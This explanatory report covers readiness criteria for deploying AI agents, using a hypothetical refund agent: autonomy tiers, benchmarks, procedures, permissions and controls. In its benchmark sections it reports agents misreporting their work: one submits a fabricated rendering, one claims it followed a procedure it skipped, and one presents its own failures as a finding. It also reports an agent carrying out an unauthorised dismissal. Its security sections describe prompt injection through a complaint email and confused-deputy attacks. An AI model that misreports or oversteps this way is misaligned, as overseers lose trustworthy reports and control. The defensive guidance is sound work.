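# Readiness criteria for deploying AI agents: documentation, integration, data quality, trained users and supervision capacity

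## What an organisation decides when it lets an AI agent act

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take steps towards a goal. A language model on its own produces text, but once a company connects it to an order database, an email account and a payment service, it can look things up, change records and send money. An organisation that deploys an agent decides which of those things the system may do and where a person has to step in. That decision depends on both how good the agent is and the organisation itself. Readiness criteria are the checks an organisation can run on its own procedures, systems, data and staff before the agent goes live.

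Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic includes only systems in which the language model directs its own process and tool use. A program that puts every case through the same fixed steps, with a language model filling in the text, could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over from it.

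A tool is a function that lets an agent fetch information from another system or change something there. A tool call is a single request to do so, such as looking up an order or issuing a payment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their tool calls, which can change the state of the world. If a chatbot gets the refund policy wrong, it misinforms a customer and a clerk can still correct the mistake, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have sent the money.

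### A refund agent

A hypothetical retailer receives 400 refund requests a day and wants an agent to handle them. The workflow (the sequence of steps by which people and software turn a request into a result) is to read the request, find the order, apply the refund rules and issue the payment.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and gives no order number. The agent searches for orders under the customer's email address. The result goes back to the language model, which produces the next step, perhaps a second tool call to fetch the rule on damaged goods, then a third to pay the customer. Nobody scripts these steps in advance. If the search returns two kettles, the agent might ask the customer which one broke, escalate the case to a person, or just pick one. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent instead of an ordinary program, but it also makes the agent harder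 to predict.

The four steps differ in risk. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to reverse. Reading records and calculating have no side effects, while they class moving funds as irreversible. Based on actions alone, they rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Access to sensitive data can raise the reading agent's risk considerably. The retailer therefore has to decide separately how much an agent does alone and what it can read or change.

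### Three stages, and two published scales

The retailer can run the same agent in three ways. In the prepare stage, the agent recommends or drafts, and a person carries out the action. In the approval stage, the agent carries out the action after a person approves it. In the unattended stage, the agent acts within set limits without a person approving each action.

Two published scales cut the same ground more finely. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

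- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or when a consequential action needs a signature.
- An observer can watch the logs and press an off-switch.

Hsu and colleagues, in a working draft for banks and their regulators, use tiers T0 to T4, which depend on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it cannot continue. Neither scale uses the three stages, so the match below is approximate.

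| Stage | What happens to a refund | User's role | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The agent drafts a decision; a clerk issues the payment | Operator, collaborator | T0 (suggests only), T1 (helps with single actions that a person starts) |
| Approval | The agent issues the payment once a clerk approves it | Consultant; approver, if every payment needs a signature | T2 (a person approves every material action) |
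| Unattended | The agent pays within limits and escalates the rest, or stops safely | Approver, for exceptions only; observer | T3 (asks for help when unsure), T4 (no approval at the time; software blocks anything outside the limits) |

The approver appears in two rows because the role covers two different jobs. A clerk who signs off every payment makes 400 decisions a day, while one who is consulted only on unusual cases might make a dozen. The observer can correct the agent only by shutting it down, so a refund agent that escalates cases even occasionally is below that level. The consultant role fits a refund desk badly because Feng and colleagues had longer projects in mind, with a plan to comment on. The nearest equivalent is a clerk who sends a proposal back with a remark.

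A higher level on either scale is not necessarily more dangerous. T3 relies on a person to take over when the agent asks, while T4 relies on the system's own ability to stop in a state that someone has tested. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research in which people monitoring a competent machine grow slow and disengaged. They conclude that a well-built T4 deployment can be safer than a T3 deployment whose human fallback is unreliable. For the retailer, a hard cap in the payment software may protect more money than alerts sent to a clerk who has stopped reading them.

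### Autonomy as a choice

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a choice developers make separately from what the agent is capable of, and reject the assumption that a better agent should simply get more freedom.

Their example compares five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and computer, each asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. In the first, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. In the second, the agent and user divide a plan between them. In the third, the agent leads and consults the user on which literature to explore. In the fourth, it interrupts only for things like a login or the format of the report, and in the fifth it delivers the finished report on its own. Since all five versions are equally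 capable, capability cannot be what sets the level of autonomy. Even a fairly weak agent can run unsupervised on a simple, well-scoped task.

This thought experiment shows that the choice exists, but it does not show that every choice is sensible. Capability still limits autonomy, as the test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy illustrates. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a user, until it passes a chosen success threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. The test therefore measures how much autonomy the agent's capability can support on those tasks. The retailer can use the result as an upper limit and pick any stage beneath it.

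It also matters who chooses. Feng and colleagues write mainly for developers, but most organisations will buy an agent or assemble one from bought parts. Hsu and colleagues therefore attach the tier to the deployment. The same product carries a different risk with read-only access in a test environment than with live payment credentials, and a vendor's label does not show which of the two the retailer is running.

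A model update, an added tool or a changed credential can take an agent outside the limits the organisation chose, without any explicit decision to change them. Staff can do the same by approving proposals without reading them. Under the draft's rules, a deployment counts as T2 only if the approval log shows people taking time over proposals and sometimes editing or rejecting them. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the deployment counts as T3, the unattended stage, regardless of the software settings. The refund agent would therefore count as unattended if a clerk clicked "approve" 400 times without reading.

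### How capable agents are now

The Remote Labor Index tests how much paid work agents can finish on their own. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each came with a brief, input files and a professional's finished work, which had taken a median of 11.5 hours. Agents received the brief and the files. Human evaluators judged whether the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's launch page for two new models, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

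Better models probably explain only part of the rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July update of the index, describes how Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened each piece of work, checked it against the brief and sent it back for repair until the work was acceptable or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project, against $50 for the other models. An organisation that buys the same model without that review loop or that budget may not get the same results.

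The update also covered a trial that replaced the human evaluators with AI judges, which overstated the score of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fabricated rendering that an evaluator could have caught only by opening the 3D model itself. An agent assigned to check another agent's refunds could make similar mistakes.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested agents on the regular office work of their own research institute, Epoch AI, against the standards it applies to employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but the institute would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its runs could not return an answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under test.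 In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the institute's standard. By then, the test no longer included making basic charts, which Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

A refund is closer to the basic chart than to the research project. It is short, the rules are fairly clear, and Hong and colleagues found that agents generally did better on clearly defined tasks. An agent is probably capable enough to handle most of the retailer's 400 requests, but neither test measures how reliably it would do so. The Remote Labor Index left out projects that require interaction with people, and it scores each project once, whereas the refund agent repeats one job all day. If the agent decided 97% of requests correctly, it would still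 get 12 a day wrong, and the percentage alone does not show whether those 12 are small overpayments or large payments to fraudsters. The retailer has to use its own cases to measure reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably the agent performs, how well it withstands changed conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails.

### What firms report, and why projects stall

Some large firms already use agents heavily, according to the companies' own figures, collected by Hsu and colleagues. The American bank BNY reports 20,000 employees building agents on its internal platform. At DBS, a bank in Singapore, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week, after human review. At DBS and Stripe, the agents' work still goes through a person before it is used.

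These figures come from large financial firms that chose to publish them, and they leave out anything those firms tried and dropped. They therefore cannot show how common agents are across the economy.

Hsu and colleagues attribute the slow and uneven adoption of AI agents to a problem of trust. Boards, customers and regulators have no shared way to check what a deployed agent may do, and many institutions struggle to say consistently which agents they have in production. Hong and colleagues point to the quality of the agents' work. Output that meets two-thirds of the standard can be helpful, but a person still has to find and fix each mistake, and for a cheap task like a refund that could easily cost more than the agent saves. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group counted stalled projects, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

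### The five readiness conditions

An organisation can act on both problems before launch. It can write down an operating boundary, the statement of the tasks, data, actions and controls for which it has cleared the agent, and it can check five conditions. Each prevents a particular failure:

- Written procedures keep the agent from guessing at rules that exist only in experienced clerks' heads.
- Safe connections to other systems keep one wrong tool call from becoming a loss that the retailer cannot limit or undo.
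- Adequate data keeps the agent from applying the right rule to the wrong order, price or delivery date.
- Trained users keep bad proposals from passing, and good ones from going to waste, because staff misjudge what the agent can do.
- Enough people to supervise keeps approval from turning into a reflex when the queue outgrows the time available to check it.

How much each condition matters depends on the stage. If the order record is wrong in the prepare stage, the clerk gets a bad draft and may notice the error. In the unattended stage, the agent pays the customer based on the same wrong record.

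## Written procedures and a written scope for the agent

The retailer needs two documents before its refund agent goes live, a procedure and an operating boundary. The procedure explains how to decide a case, including the rules, their exceptions, which record to use when two disagree, and who decides when the rules don't cover a case. The operating boundary sets out which actions the agent may take, regardless of how it decides a case. A clerk can work for years with a vague procedure and no written boundary because colleagues answer questions and a manager notices odd payments, but an agent has only what someone has given it or connected it to.

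### What experienced staff never wrote down

Company procedures rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but haven't written down. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. Under a literal reading, a claim for exactly $250 needs no approval, but an office may always have required it. An agent also has to find out who the manager is and which system to call for the approval, details that business documents usually leave out.

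In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a real patient registration procedure from a Texas health centre. Staff verify the patient's insurance in one step and again two steps later. People who work there probably know how to do this and why they do it twice, but the written procedure doesn't include either explanation.

Suppose the retailer's rule is "Refund items that arrive damaged if the customer reports it within 30 days." A few conversations with the clerks might produce the following (all details are illustrative).

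| Part of the rule | What the clerks knew | What the procedure now requires |
|---|---|---|
| "Within 30 days" | The order page shows only the dispatch date, so they look up delivery on the carrier's site | Count from the carrier's delivery date; day 30 is still in time |
| "Damaged" | They want a photo, but not for cheap items | A photo, or a damage report from the carrier, or a price under $20 |
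| "Items" | Outside sellers on the site pay their own refunds | Send the customer to the seller if the order came from one |
| "Refund" | They check for an earlier refund before paying | First confirm that nobody has refunded the item, then pay what the customer paid after discounts |
| Not mentioned | They ask a senior colleague about anything odd | Ask the customer if several orders match; escalate to the refund lead above $200, or at a third damage claim in 90 days |

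The agent now asks the customer with the cracked kettle which of the two matching orders they mean, whereas the loose rule let it pick one.

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts requirements like these into four forms: a single condition, several conditions that must all hold, several of which one is enough, and a chain to check in order. The photo rule is an "or" and the refund rule is a chain. Naming the form is useful because ordinary prose can leave it ambiguous. "A photo and a receipt or a carrier report" has two readings, and a clerk who has only used one of them won't notice the other.

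The procedure also has to distinguish between kinds of payment. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) uses complaint rules developed with hospitality and service professionals. These rules separate refunds, compensation and discretionary goodwill payments, and cap goodwill payments at $200 a case. Without that distinction, the retailer's agent might add an apology voucher under a rule that covered only refunds.

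### What happens when the rule stays ambiguous

Amazon's return policy accepts items in unused condition but doesn't specify what counts as unused for a particular product. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 return requests, each of which depended on an ambiguity in that policy, with ten simulated customers each. Four models handled all 400 scenarios, with seven possible outcomes from full refund to denial. The models all reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. Individual models also often reached different outcomes on repeated runs, with agreement ranging from 28.6% to 69.5% depending on the model.

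The researchers picked these cases for their ambiguity, so the rates don't apply to ordinary refund requests, most of which are clear. But in the unclear cases, a customer's refund could depend on which run of the agent they got. It could also depend slightly on their manner, since extraverted and anxious customers got somewhat better results than agreeable ones. Giving the agent a fixed rule for each ambiguity took little effort and modestly raised its score for adhering to the policy, by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

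### Two employees and 50 past cases

This kind of ambiguity affects people too. Borkakoty and colleagues asked two people to mark which outcomes were plausible for ten of the tasks, showing them only the task and the policy. The two disagreed substantially. The retailer can use the same method to find gaps in its own procedure.

Two employees independently decide 50 past refund requests using only the written procedure, with the original decisions hidden. For each case, they note the outcome, the rule they applied, and anything they needed to know that the procedure doesn't contain. One of them should come from outside the refund desk, because two experienced clerks may agree by following the same unwritten habit. They then compare their decisions with each other's and with the retailer's original ones.

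The disagreements are more informative than the score. Suppose the two agree on 41 of the 50 cases. If each approves 90% of requests, they would agree on about that many by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%). The nine disagreements might have three causes: a delivery date that two systems record differently, a blurred photo and a gift returned by someone other than the buyer. Each needs a new line in the procedure or a named person to decide. Cases where the two agree with each other but not with the original decision are also worth checking, since they point to an old mistake or a rule that nobody mentioned.

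A situation that occurs in one request out of 100, or four times a day at this retailer, has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 random cases. The retailer should therefore pick perhaps 20 of the 50 from cases that clerks argued about or escalated, and repeat the check on fresh cases after each revision.

### Do agents follow the procedure they have?

Nandi and colleagues built more than 1,800 synthetic tasks around industrial procedures. In early tests in 2025, two common agent designs completed only 27% and 48% of them.

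*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder test. It set 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies, each under a procedure of 20 to 124 pages. Experts wrote the base documents, and the researchers changed thresholds and named authorities from task to task so that no model could rely on memory. Programs then checked files, mailboxes and calendars for required and forbidden actions. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion, about 13 on average. In July 2026 the best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort, passed 36.2% of attempts. A month earlier no model had passed 25%, although the leaders' scores roughly doubled if one missed criterion was allowed.

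The criterion that an agent missed was often the decisive one. In one task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal. A different person, a vice-president, ordered one by email, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt that the researchers examined. In one of those attempts, it did so after searching for the authorisation and noting that there was none. In another task, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted an insurance request that relied on a laboratory result one day past its limit. It never opened the result, but reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. The retailer should therefore not accept the refund agent's own summary as evidence that it checked the delivery date.

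A refund procedure might be only three pages long, so the retailer's agent should do better than this. But an agent can retrieve the right rule and still take the wrong action, even in short cases. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a business customer who wants a refund after an outage, at a company whose policy sets its own sequence of remedies. Agents retrieved the current policy in 89 of 90 trials, but in the three set-ups they succeeded in only 22, 12 and 19 of 30 trials. The main remaining problem was that agents sometimes told the customer about an offer without making the tool call to record it.

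In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of support agents built from company documents, most failures likewise happened when the agent already had the right rule. When a request was incomplete, agents filled in default values or closed the ticket early instead of asking a question. Missing rules did far more harm than outdated copies. On one hotel refund, agents that had three or four old versions of the policy still passed all 14 attempts. If the retailer has time for only one job, it should fill gaps in its rules rather than clear out old versions.

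An agent can also reach the right outcome without following the procedure, for example when it pays a valid refund but doesn't check for an earlier one. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks, counts such cases separately. The retailer can do the same by comparing the agent's tool calls with the steps of the procedure.

### Which documents help, and which only add cost

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can open when it needs them. Skills prepared by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Agents did worse on 13 tasks when given skills, in some cases because the instructions prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed. Compact and standard-length skills added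 19 to 21.5 percentage points to the pass rate, while comprehensive ones added 0.7.

The form of a procedure also affects how well an agent performs. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) rewrote procedures as pseudo-code, a structured text halfway between prose and a program. Pseudo-code did not significantly lower performance on any of the six models tested. On banking tasks, the score rose from 70.4 with prose to 86.4 with pseudo-code, and to 92.8 when a program also gave the model the part of the procedure that applied at each moment. Weak models did worse with that added program, so the retailer would have to test it on the model it uses.

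Coding agents are the main case where added documents have not clearly helped. Developers often put an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, into a repository (the folder that holds a project's code). *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from lesser-known ones. Files written by developers raised success by 2.4 points and files written by a model lowered it by 0.5 to 2 points, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Model-written files also raised costs by 20% or more. The agents did follow the instructions. They used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

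Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness, in 288 runs with two agents on up to 17 tasks. The near-misses Khatri inspected came from a lack of programming skill, which an instruction file can't supply. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed an effect of ten points. One repository's file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes, which led Claude Code to run it less often (2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67 without the file) and finish sooner. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports a broader saving, with median completion time down 28.6% and average output down 20%, so the studies conflict on how these files affect efficiency.

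The results most likely differ from SkillsBench's because a coding agent can find most of what it needs in the code itself. The retailer's order database, by contrast, does not record why clerks skip the photo for an $18 mug. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting such files to necessary instructions that the project's existing documentation lacks. The same advice suits a refund procedure, which should include the exceptions, thresholds and names but not a general account of good customer service.

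### Could the agent work out the procedure itself?

A retailer with years of refund records might reasonably ask why its staff should write down the rules when the agent could infer them from past decisions or draft the document itself.

Simply asking an agent to write its own instructions works badly. When Li and colleagues tried this on SkillsBench with three combinations of model and software, the agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no documents. Some never opened what they had written, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. Writing also took effort away from the task, so the lower scores don't reflect only the quality of the instructions.

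The objection is much stronger if the agent can test its drafts. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried out a set of instructions, studied the records of failed attempts and wrote a revision, which a separate reviewer accepted or rejected. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the pass rate was 60.7% with the resulting instructions and 56.4% with instructions written by people. So agents can already write better instructions than people, at least for tasks where a program scores every attempt.

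The refund desk has no such program. The nearest substitute is to score drafts by how well they reproduce past decisions, which would reward the agent for copying the clerks' mistakes. Suppose the records show 40 refunds without a photo, all under $20. The clerks could have been following a sensible unwritten rule or making a mistake that fraudsters have noticed. More records of the same kind would not show which, and the retailer has to decide either way whether to keep paying these refunds.

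The agent can still do much of the work by going through last year's cases, listing the patterns that no written rule explains and drafting a rule for each. The refund lead then accepts or rejects each draft, and two employees try the result on 50 cases.

### The operating boundary, term by term

An agent may read even a good procedure and then not follow it. Panavas and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing hard limits outside the model, with software that checks tool calls. The retailer first has to write down those limits.

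Hsu and colleagues propose a format for this, the Agent Reliability Profile. It rests on one claim, that the agent works reliably within a stated scope. For a deployment D, meaning a particular model version with its tools, credentials, settings and accountable owner, the scope is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

For the refund agent, the terms might read as follows:

- **T, the autonomy tier:** T2, so a clerk approves every payment.
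- **O, the operational design domain** (the context in which the agent is meant to work): damage claims from private customers in one country, on the retailer's own orders.
- **A⁺, the permitted classes of action:** reading orders, drafting replies, and paying approved refunds.
- **A⁻, the prohibited classes:** changing customer records, contacting outside sellers, and granting access to other systems.
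- **C, the control envelope** (the safeguards around the agent): the approval step, a $200 cap in the payment software, and a log of every tool call.

Listing prohibited actions separately from permitted ones gives a tester something specific to attempt. It also reveals actions on neither list, such as issuing a voucher, which the retailer then has to add to one of them.

S(D) can be disproved because each term implies a test that the agent can fail, whereas "our agent is reliable" is too vague to disprove. The claim about T fails if the approval log shows clerks accepting proposals without checking them. The claim about O fails if the agent goes ahead with a request from a business customer instead of stopping. The claim about A⁺ fails if the agent's credentials allow other classes of action, even if it has never used them. The claim about C fails if the $200 cap is in the documentation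 but not in the running software. Passing all four tests shows only that nothing critical failed under the conditions the retailer tested.

The full profile adds the evidence, an issuer who signs the profile, an expiry condition and a set of floors, which are minimum results the agent must meet however good its average performance is. In the draft's example of an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, a single invented fact in a report violates a floor. That profile expires after one month, or when the agent or its controls materially change.

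The format is itself unproven. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether different reviewers would classify the same agent alike.

### Measured, read from settings, or merely asserted

A boundary document can be precise and still wrong, so the profile also records the evidence for each statement. The five possible entries are a measurement, a check against the deployed settings, a signed document, an attestation by a named owner, and no evidence. "The agent cannot pay more than $200" deserves more trust if a tester tried to pay $201 and was blocked than if the head of customer service signed a form.

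The draft defines three levels of assurance. At Level 1 the organisation compiles its documents and settings without running anything. At Level 2 it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. Each of the four axes (tier, domain, actions and controls) gets its own level, and the profile as a whole takes the lowest:

L(headline) = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

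Three independently verified axes and one self-reported axis therefore make a Level 1 profile.

Even Level 1 can reveal a problem, because it compares documents with settings. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential also allows writing. At the retailer, this could happen if a developer reused an existing account to save time. The Level 1 profile records the conflict. At Level 2 the retailer tests what the agent can actually do, for instance by having it try to change the delivery address on a test customer's record. If the address changes, the agent has write access despite the policy.

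## Connections to other systems, permissions and undo

The operating boundary records what the refund agent is allowed to do, but what the agent can actually do depends on its connections to the order database, the email account and the payment service, and on the account it uses for each. If these give the agent more access than the boundary allows, one wrong tool call could cross the boundary.

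### One refund, from tool call to reversal

Suppose the customer has confirmed which kettle broke and a clerk has approved the $38 refund. Several things still have to go right for the customer to get the correct amount exactly once. (All the retailer's figures and settings in this section are illustrative.)

To issue a refund, the language model produces a tool call with the tool's name, the order number and the amount, and the software around the model sends it to the payment service. The model may put in the wrong order number, or $380 instead of $38. It may also follow a prompt injection, a command that someone has planted in text the agent will process, such as a line in a complaint email that tells it to refund every order on the account. The payment service can catch many of these errors if it looks up the price itself and refuses any order that doesn't match the approved case.

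The service then authenticates the caller, meaning it checks whose account the request comes from. The agent identifies itself with a credential, usually a secret key or token. If a developer gave the agent a clerk's login, neither the service nor anyone who investigates later can tell the agent's requests from the clerk's. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal keys that an organisation never changes, shares between agents or protects poorly. Anyone who has the refund agent's key can request payments as if they were the agent.

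The permission check then decides whether this caller may make this payment on this order now. Some systems check only once, when the agent starts. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a support agent, which keeps relying on its start-up permissions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Another weakness is the "confused deputy", a trusted system that someone without permission gets to act for them. For example, a customer who can't issue a refund uses the agent's permission by talking it into issuing one. The payment service can limit both problems by checking every call against a case that a clerk has approved.

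Execution can fail even when the request is correct. Suppose the service pays the $38 but its confirmation gets lost. The agent receives an error and tries again, and the customer receives $76. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique reference, so the service pays only once if it receives the same reference twice. The reference should come from the case file, because the model might make up a new one when it retries.

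The payment service also logs the caller, the amount, the approver and the result. This log is much less useful if the agent can edit it, or if it contains only the agent's own summary. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and using separate monitoring to compare what agents report with what the systems recorded.

If the refund is wrong, a clerk can cancel it before it goes out. Once the money has reached the customer, the retailer has to ask for it back or write it off. The retailer can hold each approved refund for two hours to give clerks more time to catch mistakes, and most customers would hardly notice the delay.

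### Programming interface or screen

The agent can reach the payment service through an application programming interface (API), which is a set of requests that one program accepts from another, or it can operate the screen as a clerk would. To operate the screen, the agent receives an image of the page, chooses where to click or what to type, and gets a new image. The main advantage of this method is that it works with almost any software a clerk can use, including old systems without an API.

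Operating a screen takes more steps than calling an API, and any of them can fail. A refund that needs one API call might need 12 clicks and entries. If each succeeded 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would succeed in about 94% of refunds (0.995¹² ≈ 0.94). About 23 of the 400 daily requests would include a slip. The agent would probably notice and correct some of them, so fewer refunds would end up wrong. But slips aren't always independent, and a redesigned page could disrupt every refund on the same day.

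Permissions are also harder to restrict when an agent works through a screen. With a suitable API, the retailer can issue a credential that allows refunds up to $200 and nothing else. Through a screen, the agent can usually do everything the logged-in account may do, which may include changing a customer's address as well as issuing refunds. The log is less detailed too, because an API call has named fields for the order and amount, whereas a click may leave only a screenshot.

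The retailer should therefore use an API where one exists. For an old system without one, a developer can write an ordinary program that carries out a refund on the screen in fixed steps, and give it to the agent as a single tool. The agent then supplies the order number but can't open other pages. Before choosing, the retailer can run the same 100 past refunds both ways in a test environment and compare wrong amounts, duplicate refunds, unfinished cases and time taken.

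### Which actions can the retailer undo?

The table below lists all twelve action classes of the Agent Reliability Profile. The first two columns follow Hsu and colleagues, and the other two apply the classes to the refund desk in the approval stage.

| Class | Reversibility | At the refund desk | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | No side effects | Look up the order, delivery date and earlier refunds | Allow |
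| A2 Analyse or compute | No side effects | Work out the price paid after discounts | Allow |
| A3 Draft for a person | Fully reversible | Draft a reply | Allow |
| A4 Recommend or route | Fully reversible | Recommend a refund, or escalate | Allow |
| A5 Write internally | Reversible | Add a note to the case | Allow notes only |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Semi-reversible | Close the case | Leave to the clerk |
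| A7 Communicate externally | Hard to reverse | Send the reply | Require approval |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Partially reversible | Queue a refund that a clerk can still cancel | Require approval |
| A9 Move funds | Irreversible | Pay the refund | Require approval; cap at $200 |
| A10 File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect | None | Block |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible and risk-amplifying | Raise its own payment limit | Block |
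| A12 Delegate or create agents | Amplifying | Give its credential to another agent | Block |

The retailer's draft boundary let the agent read orders, draft replies and pay approved refunds. Working through the classes shows that it didn't cover case notes, closing cases or sending messages. Sending messages is the most important omission, because even an email asking a customer which kettle broke is external communication, and the retailer can't easily take back a promise the agent makes in it.

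The classes are too coarse to serve as permissions on their own. A case note and a change to a customer's record both fall under A5, but the retailer wants to allow the first and prohibit the second. In their example of a coding agent, Hsu and colleagues permit only one A5 action, opening a pull request (a proposed code change that someone else must accept). The retailer should likewise list individual actions under each class.

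An action's class also depends on how the retailer builds the system around it. An immediate payment belongs in A9, but the same refund with a two-hour hold is closer to A8, where Hsu and colleagues put trades that someone can still cancel. Splitting the work between agents can have the opposite effect. If one agent retrieves the order, another prepares the payment and a third submits it, together they can move money even though none of them could do the whole job alone, so the retailer has to test them as one system.

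### Controls to set up before the first live refund

Each control in the table has a test that the retailer can run before launch.

| Control | Setting for the refund agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Its own account, which no person or other agent uses | Pick ten payments and tell from the log alone whether a clerk or the agent made each |
| Least privilege (the minimum access the task needs) | Refunds only on orders with an open, approved case | Request a refund on an order without a case; the service should refuse |
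| Short-lived credentials | A token that expires after 15 minutes | Copy a token and use it an hour later; it should fail |
| Spending and rate limits | $200 a refund, 60 refunds an hour, $20,000 a day | Send 61 small test refunds in an hour; the last should wait |
| Test environment | Invented customers and a payment service that moves no money | Try the test credential on the live system; it should fail |
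| Complete logs | Every call, result, approver and refusal, stored where the agent can't edit them | Have someone uninvolved reconstruct one refund from the log |
| Tested rollback | A two-hour hold on payments and backups of the order records | Cancel 20 queued refunds and restore a deleted test order, and time both |

A cap on each refund doesn't limit the total loss. The most the retailer can lose before someone stops a fault is roughly

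loss = cap per refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone notices

If the approval step failed and a faulty agent paid a $200 refund every second for half an hour, the $200 cap alone would allow a loss of $360,000. Adding a limit of 60 refunds an hour would reduce the loss to $6,000 (30 × $200). The desk receives 50 requests an hour over an eight-hour day, so this limit would rarely delay a legitimate refund for long.

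The safest restriction is to leave a capability out, which is one of the 55 controls in Hsu and colleagues' catalogue. If the agent has no tool for changing customer records, neither a prompt injection nor a misread rule can make it change one through its tools. An instruction such as "never change customer records" works only if the model follows it every time.

Logs need to be selective to be useful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that agents' logs can be long, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes important entries hard to find. For a refund, the retailer mainly needs the tool calls, the data they returned, the version of the procedure in force and the clerk's decision. It should also log refused calls, because a sudden run of them may be the first sign of an attack or a broken connection.

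Restoring a database from a backup repairs the retailer's own records but doesn't recall a payment or an email. Those need a further action, such as cancelling the payment or sending the customer a correction. The retailer should therefore write down how to reverse or correct each action it allows the agent to take, and check that the agent's operators have permission to carry out those steps.

### The six agencies' advice

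The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping the process. The retailer could, for instance, use a simple program to refund every damaged item under $20 and reserve the agent for cases that require reading and judgement.

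It isn't clear whether refunds count as low-risk, because the amounts are small but the payments are hard to reverse and the customer data may be sensitive. The guidance sets no dollar threshold. It tells organisations to classify each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. On that reading, a $38 refund with a cap and a hold could count as low-risk, but an agent with unrestricted access to the payment account would not.

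An appendix lists security measures for organisations to consider before they bring in an agent. The design measures include strong authentication, least privilege, encryption, rate limiting and a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes can't spread). They also include limiting access to only the resources, operations and period a job needs, and replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. The development measures include using only components that the owner fully understands, examining suppliers' software, working out in advance how an attacker might proceed, and practising incident response.

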